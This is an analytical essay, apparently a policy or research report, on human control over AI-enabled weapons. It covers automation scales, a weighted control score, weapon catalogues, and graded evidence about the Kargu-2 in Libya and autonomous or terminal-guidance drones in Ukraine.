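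The thermostat comparison fits a battlefield less well than an office. A thermostat's owner can usually find out who is coming to a meeting, but a commander may not know that a harvest crew will enter the field at two. Ramos gives the example of a child crouched by a road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but argues that close combat on the ground needs a person's judgment at the time. His own mistake shows that such judgment can fail, but not that a rule written the day before would have done better.

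Wood also assumes that the states using these weapons act in good faith, since rules would be pointless otherwise. That assumption is fair, but a commander acting in good faith can still widen the search area after a bad week.

### When everyone has some control

Critics also reply that control spread over many people may belong to none of them. Suppose that, before the mistaken strike on the farmer's seed drill, an engineer had set the software's confidence threshold using desert footage. The commander had allowed strikes near the village, assuming that staff would check each one. The analyst had assumed that the software was trained on farm machinery, and the approving officer had assumed that the analyst had looked closely at the tarpaulin. All four would have had some control over the strike without any of them establishing that the object was a launcher.

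Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive feature made with the AI Now Institute, follows a fictional attack through six stages, from gathering data to assessing the damage. Early on, software scanning satellite images flags unusual activity at twelve sites, and the military treats them all as potential targets. One is a disused community centre with unmarked trucks coming and going. Airwars says that overlapping algorithms like these are making human oversight disappear. The feature can't show how often that happens, because its case is invented, but it illustrates how an early guess can be given more weight at later stages.

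Sharing control can help, as defenders of the official view point out, because one person may catch what another missed. But the checks must be independent, and someone must have both the duty and the power to stop. An army that relies on testing for part of its control must also test the people. Opinio Juris recommends evaluating the model together with its data, interface, operators, command structure and working pace, because software that does well on a fixed test may behave differently in a hurried targeting cell.

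In the mission that Small Wars Journal imagines, the system records every action so that someone can reconstruct it later, but real records may be much poorer. Asked about reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024 that led to civilian deaths, the US military said it could not determine whether AI was involved, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*. A military that cannot tell whether software contributed to a strike will struggle to show that its testing and planning controlled the software.

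### The disputed facts

Some critics would object to machines selecting human targets even if the machines made fewer mistakes than people. Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts, and Congress could ask for some of them. Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, propose questions for Defense Department officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. The views set out so far depend on the answers to these:

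- How long does a reviewer have for each target, and how much checking have other people already done?
- What can the reviewer see that did not come from the software under review?
- How often do reviewers refuse a target, and what happens to them afterwards? A very low refusal rate could mean that the software is good or that nobody is checking, so it has to be read alongside the error rate.
- Do people using the software hit the wrong target more or less often than similar staff without it?
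- How tightly do commanders limit the area, duration and permitted targets of an autonomous weapon, and do they loosen those limits as a war goes on?
- How much can change at the target between the last human judgment and the strike, and can anyone still call the strike off?
- Did the force test the software with its real operators, at the pace they would face in war?
- After a strike, can investigators establish what the software contributed, what each person checked, and who could have stopped it?

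## How researchers have tried to measure human involvement

Several of the disputed facts are quantities, such as how many minutes a reviewer has for each target or how many weapons can attack without approval. Armed forces rarely publish these numbers, so researchers have devised scales and scores that anyone with access to a system could apply, and have compiled catalogues of weapons from public sources.

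### Scales of automation

Engineers were ranking the division of work between people and computers long before diplomats began to discuss autonomous weapons. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who studied how people work with machines, published a ten-level version of a scale that Sheridan had helped to write in the 1970s for remotely operated undersea vehicles. Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor, later proposed five levels specifically for weapons. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, adapt his levels for their study of air defences. The two scales line up roughly like this:

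| Level (Parasuraman and colleagues) | What the computer does | Nearest of Sharkey's levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | A person deliberates about each target before attacking |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | A person chooses from the program's list of targets |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | A person chooses from the program's list of targets |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The program selects a target and a person must approve |
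| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The program selects a target and a person must approve |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes it within a set time | The program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The program selects and attacks without a person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | The program selects and attacks without a person |
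| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | The program selects and attacks without a person |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The program selects and attacks without a person |

Levels 7 to 10 differ only in what the person finds out afterwards. That can matter a great deal in a chemical plant, where an operator who learns of a mistake may be able to reverse it. Nobody can reverse a missile strike, so it makes sense that Sharkey has a single level in place of these four.

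Parasuraman and his colleagues divided a system's work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage could have its own level, because they did not expect one number to describe the whole system. For the launcher in the barn, software might gather and sort the drone footage with almost no human help and then suggest a strike, which an officer has to approve before a crew launches the munition by hand. Calling that attack "level 5" would accurately describe the officer's decision but would leave out how much of the officer's file was produced by software.

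Bode and Watts argue that the difference between approval and veto can disappear in practice, because an operator who has seconds to approve a shot at an incoming missile has, in effect, a time-limited veto. This is probably right about how much thinking the operator can do, but the two arrangements still differ when the operator does nothing. If the operator freezes or is looking at another screen, a weapon that needs approval does not fire, while a weapon that only allows a veto does.

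Researchers also disagree about where the loop terms fall on these scales. Bode and Watts place a person who must approve the program's choice *on* the loop, because that person is only reacting to what the machine selected. Under the more common definition, which depends on whether the weapon can fire without approval, the same person is *in* the loop. Two researchers could therefore agree about everything a missile battery's crew does and still classify the battery differently.

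Both scales rank arrangements without measuring the distance between them. Moving from level 4 to level 5 may give up more or less control than moving from 5 to 6, so an average level for an army's weapons would mean very little. The scales also don't measure effort, so an officer who studies a file for an hour and one who approves it in four seconds both work at level 5.

### A weighted score

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, try to go beyond simple ranking by using five questions to score human control between 0 and 1. They designed the score for cyber weapons that choose targets and actions without a person approving each one, but the questions also make sense for a drone.

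| Dimension | Weight | Scores 0 if | Scores 1 if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.25 | Nobody documented how the system behaves before deployment | Testers have described its behaviour in all the conditions of its use |
| Prediction | 0.25 | The people authorising it cannot tell what it will select | They can list the possible targets in advance |
| Override | 0.30 | Nobody can abort | A designated operator can abort at any time |
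| Time | 0.10 | An action becomes irreversible as soon as anyone can see it | People have hours or more to step in |
| Audit | 0.10 | No log of its actions survives | A body outside the unit can review full logs |

To get the total, multiply each score by its weight and add up the results.

Suppose an army sends a loitering munition to look for rocket launchers in a valley. Engineers have tested it in nearly all the conditions it will meet, so it gets 0.9 for understanding. The army has a good idea of which vehicles are in the valley, which is worth 0.8 for prediction. Jamming usually cuts the radio link, so override gets only 0.2. Even when the link works, the crew sees the munition begin its dive a few seconds before impact, so time gets 0.1. The unit keeps records but shows them to no outsider, and gets 0.5 for audit. The total is:

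(0.25 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.8) + (0.30 × 0.2) + (0.10 × 0.1) + (0.10 × 0.5) = 0.545

Someone who thinks control mostly means being able to stop an attack might raise the weight of override to 0.50 and cut understanding and prediction to 0.15 each, which gives the munition a score of 0.415. Someone who thinks people exercise control mainly through planning might give understanding and prediction 0.40 each, override 0.10, and the other two factors 0.05 each. The same munition, used by the same people, then scores 0.73.

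Changing the weights can also change which of two weapons looks better controlled. For example, an automatic gun that defends an airbase against incoming rockets might score 0.9 for override, because its supervisor has a stop button that nearly always works. It would score 0 for time, because it fires before the supervisor can see what it is firing at. Its other scores could be 0.5 for understanding, 0.4 for prediction and 0.5 for audit.

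| Weights | Munition | Gun |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| More weight on override | 0.415 | 0.635 |
| More weight on understanding and prediction | 0.730 | 0.475 |

The two weapons get the same score with the published weights. In the other rows, the result depends on whether the weights favor the final decision or the planning before it. The score can't resolve the disagreement over which of these stages control lies in, because choosing the weights means taking a position on it.

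Adding the scores together creates another problem, as the gun's result shows. Its stop button accounts for 0.27 of its total score of 0.545, although a stop button is of little use to someone who has no time to press it. Multiplying the override and time scores would have given zero. Nayak and colleagues recognize that a high score in one area can offset a low score in another. They give the example of a system that scores 0.60 on override and perfectly on everything else, and still exceeds one of their pass marks.

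That pass mark rises with the chance that the target is civilian. With the published weights, it is 0.7π + 0.3(1 − 1/R), where π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target is civilian and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. Nayak and colleagues set R at 15 and say that no court has adopted this figure. The pass mark is then 0.875 if π is 0.85, and 0.98 if the target is certainly civilian.

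The munition's total of 0.545 would be enough for any target with up to about a 38 per cent chance of being civilian. Few commanders would defend that in public. Nayak and colleagues guard against such results by also requiring a minimum score on each dimension. The minimum for override is about 0.93, and the munition falls far short of it. In this example, only the separate minimums are useful, and an inspector would learn more from the five scores than from their total.

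Nayak and colleagues scored eleven cyber operations that governments or security companies have attributed to states. The totals ranged from 0.19 to 0.66, all below the pass mark they used for comparison. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, scored 0.44. Only an imaginary, carefully governed defensive system passed, with 0.91. The researchers gave the lower score where public reports left a question open. This rule favours their finding that no real operation passes, because it treats secrecy as a lack of control, although they describe it as a bias against that finding.

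Nayak and colleagues also had three separate instances of a language model score the same cases from the scoring guide and one-line summaries. The three sets of scores were close to one another, but for the real operations they averaged 0.20 lower than the paper's. The imaginary system scored 0.80 to 0.82, below the pass mark of 0.875. Copies of one model may share biases, so their agreement is weak evidence that human experts would agree. The researchers call their weights illustrative and have designed an expert panel to set new ones, but have not yet run it.

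### Minutes per target

For decision-support software, the arithmetic behind the critics' worry about speed gives a cruder but perhaps more informative measure:

minutes per target = reviewers × working minutes each ÷ targets

Suppose six reviewers each spend 400 minutes of a shift checking targets, and 240 targets arrive. They have 6 × 400 ÷ 240 = 10 minutes for each. An outsider can calculate this from those three numbers without learning how the software works or whom the army is attacking.

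The result is most useful as an upper limit. If it came to twenty seconds, those reviewers could not have studied every file, whatever their orders were. An average of ten minutes is less conclusive, because the reviewers might give 40 difficult targets 50 minutes each and the other 200 only two minutes each, which adds up to the same 2,400 minutes. This could be sensible if the reviewers were good at telling which targets were difficult, but it would be dangerous if they relied on the software's own confidence rating, because they would then look least carefully at the mistakes it had rated with the most confidence.

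Targets also arrive unevenly. If 120 of the 240 came in during a single hour, the six reviewers would have had three minutes for each of those, even though the average for the shift stayed at ten. If the rules require two reviewers to read every file, each reviewer has an average of five minutes per file.

The measure also leaves out earlier checks. If another 54 analysts had each spent 400 minutes checking the same 240 targets before the files reached the reviewers, that would add 90 minutes of analyst time per target. A fair comparison between two armies would have to count everyone who checks targets and include the targets that analysts rejected. It would still not show what information the reviewers had, and a reviewer can check a target better in ten minutes with live footage and a map of the neighbouring houses than in an hour with one cropped photograph.

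For weapons that fire automatically, Bode and Watts use similar stand-ins for human involvement, namely the time between detecting a target and engaging it, and the number of targets a system can handle at once. Many of the short-range systems they studied reportedly take about six seconds. The Russian S-400, a long-range missile system, reportedly takes nine to ten seconds and can handle up to 36 targets at once. One person supervising 36 engagements in ten seconds would have about a quarter of a second for each.

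These figures describe a machine at its fastest and often come from the company that sells it. They support the claim that nobody can deliberate about each shot once the automatic mode is on. They do not show how often crews turn that mode on, or how long a crew takes to decide in manual mode when an unidentified aircraft is still several minutes away.

### Four catalogues of weapons

Researchers can count weapons that can attack without approval by reading many brochures, without access to operations rooms. *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) recounts that Heather Roff, then at Arizona State University, compiled a survey in 2016 after the International Committee of the Red Cross asked for more data on weapons in service. The dataset accompanied *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for UN delegates by Roff and Richard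 Moyes, who ran Article 36, the British campaign group that coined the term "meaningful human control".

A year later, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) presented a larger dataset in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Bode and Watts published their catalogue of air defences in 2021, followed by the *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023).

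| Catalogue | Sample | Sources | Coding | Able to attack without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roff's survey, 2016 | 284 systems from the US, Russia, China, Germany and France | Public information on the largest manufacturers' products | About 20 variables, mostly yes or no | Coded for each system, but the published summaries give trends, not a total |
| Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017 | 381 systems, armed and unarmed, from 12 countries | Trade guides, company material, news, interviews, videos | Functions of each system, with a grade for reliability | 49, with a caveat |
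| Bode and Watts, 2021 | 28 air-defence systems | Company and ministry material, think tanks, news, earlier databases | Mainly written descriptions | Described system by system |
| Watts and Bode, 2023 | 24 loitering munitions | Much the same, plus social media | Mainly written descriptions | A minority |

Roff's survey has the most ambitious coding scheme. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, a set of slides by Roff and Moyes (2017), lists homing, navigation, ranking targets and learning among the survey's variables. Roff combined the variables into three indices, each with a maximum of 1. Self-mobility measures how much a weapon moves by itself, and self-direction measures how much it finds and identifies targets by itself. Self-determination covers setting goals, learning and deciding to engage. Conn reports that most "smart" weapons scored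 high on self-mobility and self-direction, while few if any had self-determination.

The survey's self-determination index combines the engagement decision, which is the variable closest to human approval, with goal-setting and learning. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a weapon can't attack by itself. A simple radar-hunting weapon such as the Harpy can, but it would score low because it sets no goals and learns nothing. The index is better suited to tracking how sophisticated weapons are than whether a person has to approve their attacks.

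Other researchers would need the underlying data to separate these things, but Bode and Watts found in 2021 that Arizona State University's website no longer offered it. Descriptions of the sample also differ. Roff told Conn that she had looked at weapons already deployed, whereas Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016) describes the database as covering emerging weapons too.

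### SIPRI's 49

Boulanin and Verbruggen come closest to answering the question directly. In April 2017 their dataset held 175 armed systems, 195 unarmed ones and 11 whose status was unclear. They found that 154 of the 381 used autonomy for at least part of targeting, and divided these as follows:

- 50 found or tracked targets but left the decision to attack to a person.
- 49 had the capacity to engage targets without a person's direct involvement.
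- 31 helped people to decide, but public sources did not show whether they could also attack by themselves.
- 24 were systems that found targets for others to attack, nearly all of them unarmed.

The 49 systems can be reported as 13 per cent of all the systems in the dataset, 28 per cent of the armed ones, or 32 per cent of those with autonomous targeting. None of these figures is the share of the world's weapons that can attack without approval, because Boulanin and Verbruggen searched for systems with autonomous functions, which excluded weapons such as ordinary rifles.

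The figure of 49 is also less certain than it looks. According to a footnote, researchers could not establish from open sources whether the recognition software was linked to automatic fire control, which a weapon would need to attack without direct approval. The footnote may be misplaced, since it would fit the 31 unclear systems better. As printed, it means that the 49 systems were believed, but not confirmed, to be able to fire by themselves.

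The count leaves out some weapons that probably belong in it. Boulanin and Verbruggen excluded guided missiles from the dataset because mapping them would have required a separate study. Their report does, however, describe the British Dual-Mode Brimstone missile, which can search an assigned area for armoured vehicles and pick one to hit. They found that it had no mode requiring a person to approve the target after launch, although an operator could choose to guide it with a laser.

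Most of the 49 systems defend ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles. Boulanin and Verbruggen identified 17 models of active protection system, which shoot down rockets and missiles aimed at a tank. All 17 were designed to fire without waiting for a person, but only seven were in use at the time. They also identified four operational loitering munitions that could find and attack targets on their own, all Israeli: the Harpy, the Harop, the Harpy NG and the Orbiter 1K. All but the original Harpy also had a mode in which a person made the decision, and the autonomous mode seemed to be reserved for attacking air defences.

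In the total of 49, a weapon that intercepts rockets counts the same as one that searches for vehicles to attack, although they pose very different risks to civilians. Calling all 49 "killer robots" is therefore misleading, because many of them were built to shoot at rockets. Dismissing the others because there were few of them in 2017 would be just as misleading.

### What the later catalogues add

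Bode and Watts studied only 28 systems, but in depth. Eleven are short-range systems that act as a last line of defence, eleven protect a wider area, and six intercept ballistic missiles. At least sixty countries have operated them. Bode and Watts traced how upgrades changed each system, and concluded that operators had moved from actively controlling the systems to passively supervising them, a job that was smaller but harder to do well.

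Bode and Watts picked their 28 systems to cover major arms producers and all three types of air defence. They also included systems that had shot down airliners and some that campaigners had described as unproblematic. This is a sensible way to find out how control can fail, but it can't show how common failure is, because a percentage calculated from these systems would mostly reflect how they were picked.

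The 2023 catalogue covers weapons that are more often used to attack. According to a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2023), 14 of the 24 munitions have target profiles that include people. In SIPRI's earlier dataset, only one type of weapon, the robotic sentry gun, had software that detected human targets. This difference doesn't prove that software had begun to choose people between the two studies, because a munition made for use against people may still rely on an operator to pick them out.

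Most existing loitering munitions seem to rely on an operator. Royal Holloway, where Watts worked, summarises the accompanying report, Bode and Watts (2023), *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, as finding that in most of them a human authorises strikes on targets the system has designated. That puts most of them at the level on Sharkey's scale where a program selects targets and a person approves them, so both officials and critics can cite the finding in their favour.

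The four catalogues are not independent of one another. Bode and Watts drew on SIPRI's and Roff's work, and Watts and Bode used existing catalogues again in 2023. A manufacturer's exaggeration in an early dataset could therefore be repeated in a later one and look like confirmation. Manufacturers have reason to exaggerate. Bode and Watts cite evidence given to a British parliamentary committee that defence companies exaggerate autonomy in their marketing and understate it at the United Nations.

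### How a definition changes the count

Anyone who catalogues autonomous weapons has to decide what counts as autonomous. Roff told Conn that even the American definition, which refers to weapons that "select and engage" targets, leaves unclear whether selecting means more than detecting. A missile-defence radar, for example, detects hundreds of objects without picking any of them to attack.

British doctrine in 2017 used a much narrower definition, under which an autonomous system had to be able to understand "higher-level intent and direction". Probably none of SIPRI's 49 systems would have qualified, since they match signals against stored patterns and do not understand a commander's intent. Britain could therefore say that it had no autonomous weapons while operating the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. A House of Lords committee later urged the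 government to align its definition with those of other countries.

A 2025 primer from INSS says that loitering munitions that home on radar emissions or GPS signals can be fully autonomous, while those that use cameras need an operator to select the target. Radar-homing munitions fit the American definition of an autonomous weapon well, because they find their own targets. But if a munition only uses GPS to reach coordinates that a person entered, that person has selected the target, and the munition is autonomous mainly in the sense that it flies there alone. A list of autonomous weapons that included both would therefore mix weapons that select their own targets with weapons that only navigate by themselves.

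INSS also expects better recognition software to make camera-guided munitions fully autonomous. Such a change may be hard to see from outside, because the airframe, camera and warhead could all stay the same. Databases built around hardware would not show it. The Vertical Flight Society's *Database of One-Way Attack Drones* (2023), for example, has columns for wingspan, payload, range, endurance and speed, but none for who approves an attack.

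### From capability to use

Catalogues are good evidence that a capability exists, and they also show how far it has spread. Boulanin and Verbruggen's study for SIPRI showed that some weapons able to fire without human approval had been in service for decades. It found automatic air defences in at least 89 countries, but active protection systems in only ten.

Trends are harder to establish. Roff saw a push towards better target identification, communication and learning, and Bode and Watts found that software upgrades gradually added automation. But a survey of weapons in service leaves out those that armies have scrapped, and a catalogue of finished products leaves out those they never bought. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe American, British and German projects for loitering munitions that could attack by themselves, all cancelled before they entered service. The reasons included cost,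 technical trouble and controversy over autonomous targeting. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon that it could not control at all times. So autonomy did not increase steadily, at least until 2017. SIPRI's figures are also too old to represent today's arsenals.

The catalogues, like a Patriot battery's specification, can show which modes a weapon has but not which one a crew used in a particular attack. Watts and Bode say they cannot know whether armed forces have fielded the autonomous functions they list, because the rules of engagement are uncertain. Bode and Watts had earlier given a similar warning about air defences, adding that those rules constantly change.

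The amount of human involvement in a weapon can depend on a setting, as it does in the Super aEgis II, a sentry gun made by the South Korean company DODAAM that can detect a person up to three kilometres away in daylight. DODAAM originally designed the gun to detect an intruder, issue a spoken warning and open fire on its own. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. The company then gave it three modes, with a person in, on or out of the loop. According to DODAAM, every customer had chosen the first mode, in which a person must enter a password and give the order to shoot. A customer could later switch modes without changing the gun's entry in a catalogue.

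## Weapons that strike without approval of each target: Libya, Ukraine and Russia

Weapons such as the Harpy, or the Patriot in auto-fire mode, have long picked their own targets. The current dispute is about newer weapons, whose cameras and recognition software can look for vehicles or people on the ground. It is hard to find out whether a crew has ever let one attack something that no person had chosen.

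The evidence is uneven, so the claims need grading. A claim is *established* if independent sources agree, or if someone admits it against their own interest. It is *probable* if the evidence is good but comes mostly from one side. It is *unproven* if it rests on a single uncorroborated account, or if the evidence would look the same whether a person or the weapon picked the target.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

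The best-known case rests on two sentences in a 548-page report. In 2020 the UN-backed Government of National Accord, with weapons and advisers from Turkey, was fighting Khalifa Haftar's forces for western Libya. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigates breaches of the arms embargo, wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating Haftar troops. It added that these systems were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter with an explosive charge, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM.

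The wording is weaker than some newspapers' reports that robots had hunted people for the first time. The "or" means that ordinary piloted drones, which the government's side also had, may have done the hunting. "Programmed to attack" describes how someone set up a weapon, and an operator could have picked a truck on a screen before the munition finished its dive without a link to the operator. Only the word "find" suggests that the weapon searched for targets, and the passage gives no date, place or victim for such an attack.

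The Panel lists its sources for this part of the report together, so a reader can't tell which of them supports the claim about programming: confidential military sources, the UN mission's reporting, two published analyses, its own work or social media commentary. The Panel also didn't need to settle that claim, because showing that Turkey had supplied the drone was enough to find a breach of the embargo. It recorded that transfer as identified on 27 May 2020.

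Later accounts have added to what the Panel wrote. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study in the ICRC's online casebook, reprints an article from The Verge according to which Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drones. The Panel used those words about Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems. It also lists a Harpy among the weapons that reached the government's side. A Harpy diving on a Pantsir's radar would fit much of the language about autonomous weapons without involving AI or an attack on a person, though the Panel does not say that this happened.

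The Verge's experts disagreed about how much to infer from the report. Zachary Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that the Kargu-2 used machine learning to attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the drone could work autonomously, but said "we don't necessarily know if it was" used that way. He also pointed out that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, so it is hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

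Turkish denials don't quite agree with one another. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said an operator has to press a button before the drone attacks, according to EurAsian Times. Turkey's procurement chief, in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, conceded that "technologically, we can put this capability on the field", but said Turkish forces never used it and that people also controlled the flight to the target. Turkish military sources told Gürcan (2021), writing for Al-Monitor, that Kargu-2s had flown to their target areas autonomously in Libya, after which operators on the ground decided whether to strike. All these people had reasons to deny an autonomous attack, but less reason to volunteer that the drone was in Libya or that Turkey could field the capability.

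The evidence therefore establishes that forces used the Kargu-2 in Libya, and the drone could probably attack without a link to an operator. There is no proof that it chose its own targets there. Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at the University of Exeter, thought that people looking for the first autonomous killing were missing more important issues. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), he argued that commanders could lawfully use such a weapon without supervising it if they confined it to places where they expected no civilians. He also acknowledged that the retreat in Libya would be a hard case, because a camera may not recognise that someone is wounded or trying to surrender.

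### When the link drops

In Ukraine, the evidence is much better, but for a more modest kind of autonomy. Pilots steer most small attack drones using live video from the drone's camera. Jamming can cut the link to the drone, as can trees or a ridge when it descends, so the pilot often loses the picture just before impact. An unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that hit rates for manually controlled drones had fallen to 30–50 per cent, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*.

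Terminal guidance is software that steers a munition over the last stretch to a target, often after the operator's link is lost. For example, a pilot marks a truck on the screen, and the software follows it from one video frame to the next, adjusting course to keep it in view. If the link drops, the software keeps steering toward the truck, and the pilot can no longer call off the strike.

How much control this takes from the pilot depends on how far the drone guides itself. *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) describes Ukrainian drones using machine vision for the final several hundred metres. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that drones with automatic target recognition can lock on from up to 2 kilometres away. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds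 and 2 kilometres in 72. Little changes for a truck on an empty road in 11 seconds, but in 72 it could reach a village or stop to pick up a family.

Drones with quite different arrangements can all earn the description "AI-guided":

| Arrangement | Who picks the target | What happens when the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Manual flight | The pilot | The drone will probably miss |
| Terminal guidance | The pilot, by marking it on the screen | The software keeps steering towards the marked target |
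| Recognition with approval | The software proposes it and the pilot accepts | The software can finish the attack if the pilot has already accepted |
| Autonomous search | The software, within an area that people set | Nothing changes, because the drone needs no link |

Only the last row meets the definition of an autonomous weapon system. The row above it may deserve more attention, because the pilot's role there can shrink without disappearing. *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, struck it. Already without an operator"), an October 2026 report by Kuzakov and Martyshchenko for Radio Svoboda, quotes an enthusiastic user who said "You might not even see this target," but the AI sees it from a kilometre away and aims with a little square. A pilot who can't make out what is inside the square is relying on the software to identify it, whether or not the drone waits for permission.

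Ukraine's defence ministry says that the country's long-range drones navigate without GPS by comparing roads, rivers and other features with stored satellite images. On the final approach they switch from manual guidance to autonomous control and look for military equipment, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). The ministry's general description covers both software that mostly navigates to a location the crew loaded before launch, such as a particular fuel depot, and software that selects a target by picking one vehicle from several in the area.

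Ukrainian drones finish attacks on their own against targets a person has marked, as Ukrainian officials, manufacturers and outside analysts all report. The technique is not new or unique to Ukraine. Just Security notes that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target after losing contact, although operators flew it most of the way and gave up control only at the final dive.

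### How many, and how accurate

*Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026), an article for the defence publisher Janes, cites a defence source. The source confirmed on 2 September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia over three months, or about 110 a day, and said most of those strikes used "AI guidance and targeting". An American company founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, makes the Hornet, which has a range of over 200 kilometres. According to Janes' reference work, the Hornet's optical system can detect, track and engage targets autonomously.

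This evidence is good enough to make it probable that software played a large part in thousands of strikes, but it is unproven whether the Hornets chose their own targets. "Targeting" could mean that the software recognised a depot whose picture the crew had loaded, or that it searched a road for trucks. A Russian security source, quoted by the state news agency Tass on the same day, said that most of the drones reaching Russia fly pre-programmed routes, while operators control some of those sent at high-value targets. This does not confirm that the drones choose targets, because a pre-programmed route shows only that a drone navigates by itself.

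The Hornets are also a small part of Ukraine's drone war. Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (2025) reported that the armed forces expected to receive 3 million first-person-view drones by the end of 2025. Censor.NET's *Defence Forces have struck more than 800,000 enemy targets with drones* (2026) reported the defence minister's announcement in June that drones had struck over 800,000 verified targets since the start of the year. There appears to be no public figure for how many of those strikes used terminal guidance, let alone how many came from drones that searched for a target. Anyone who gives a percentage for "autonomous" drones in Ukraine should say which row of the table they are counting.

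The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a terminal-guidance module that costs about $50 and reportedly achieves up to four times the success rate of pilots alone. A fourfold increase is impossible for pilots who already hit 30 to 50 per cent of the time, since even four times 30 per cent is 120 per cent. It is possible where heavy jamming has cut their success rate to 15 or 20 per cent. A hit shows only that the drone reached what the pilot marked, which may not have been the right target.

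Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. This is the most useful figure for software that finds targets itself, but it measures what the software misses, which matters most to an army trying not to waste drones. Civilians would care more about how often the software mistakes a tractor for a military truck. Matviyuk gave no figure for that, and it can't be inferred from the share of targets missed.

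### What Ukrainians say about approval

Matviyuk said that an operator always orders the final strike, "to prevent civilians from getting under the blow". Every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Air Force Times for the article said the same. A Ukrainian commander told New Scientist that his unit uses only semi-autonomous tools, with a person picking the target and starting the attack, according to a second-hand summary, AI Directory's *Ukrainian drone maker claims autonomous drones killed soldiers*.

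These statements fit the technical limits. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) judged that drones with machine vision could home in on a target after losing their signal but could not yet tell targets apart independently. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that they couldn't hit moving trucks yet. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (September 2026), from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, still said that AI could not fully replace the operator. An army has a practical reason to keep trained pilots if software misses most of what they would find.

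That reason will weaken as the software improves. Matviyuk also said that his company supports using "the human element less and less", and that automatic targeting works well in large offensives against uncamouflaged targets. People probably still pick the targets in most Ukrainian drone attacks, but this is not a settled principle, and the evidence for it is mainly what manufacturers and officers say about themselves.

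Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, shows how people and software can share the choice of target. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. Each quadcopter could then adjust its path after losing its radio signal, identify and prioritise targets with its own vision software, and detonate on impact. An operator could, for example, choose a row of parked aircraft and leave the software to choose which one to hit. Under the American directive, that would probably still count as semi-autonomous.

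An airfield is also a lower-risk place to do this, because parked aircraft don't scatter like the tanks in Just Security's hypothetical swarm attack, and mistaking one bomber for another would not matter to the Ukrainians. People probably chose the target groups, but there is no proof of how many drones lost their signal and finished the attack alone.

Headlines often leave out the human's role. In the same month, Kovalenko (2025) wrote in *Українські дрони з ШІ змінюють хід війни*, a summary of a Financial Times report, that Ukrainian AI drones were hitting Russian targets "without a pilot". That can be true of the last few seconds of an attack even when a pilot picked the target.

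### The "Terminator mode" test

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a drone company, told New Scientist that Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front in 2024, set to attack anything they found in a defined area. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Crews later inspected the area with piloted drones and concluded that the ten had killed "a couple of soldiers" and destroyed "one truck".

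According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the test took place near Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024 and became public only on 10 June 2026. If the account is accurate, there is little room to dispute that the drones were autonomous, because people chose the area and launched them, but nobody picked the soldiers or the truck as targets or could have called off the attack.

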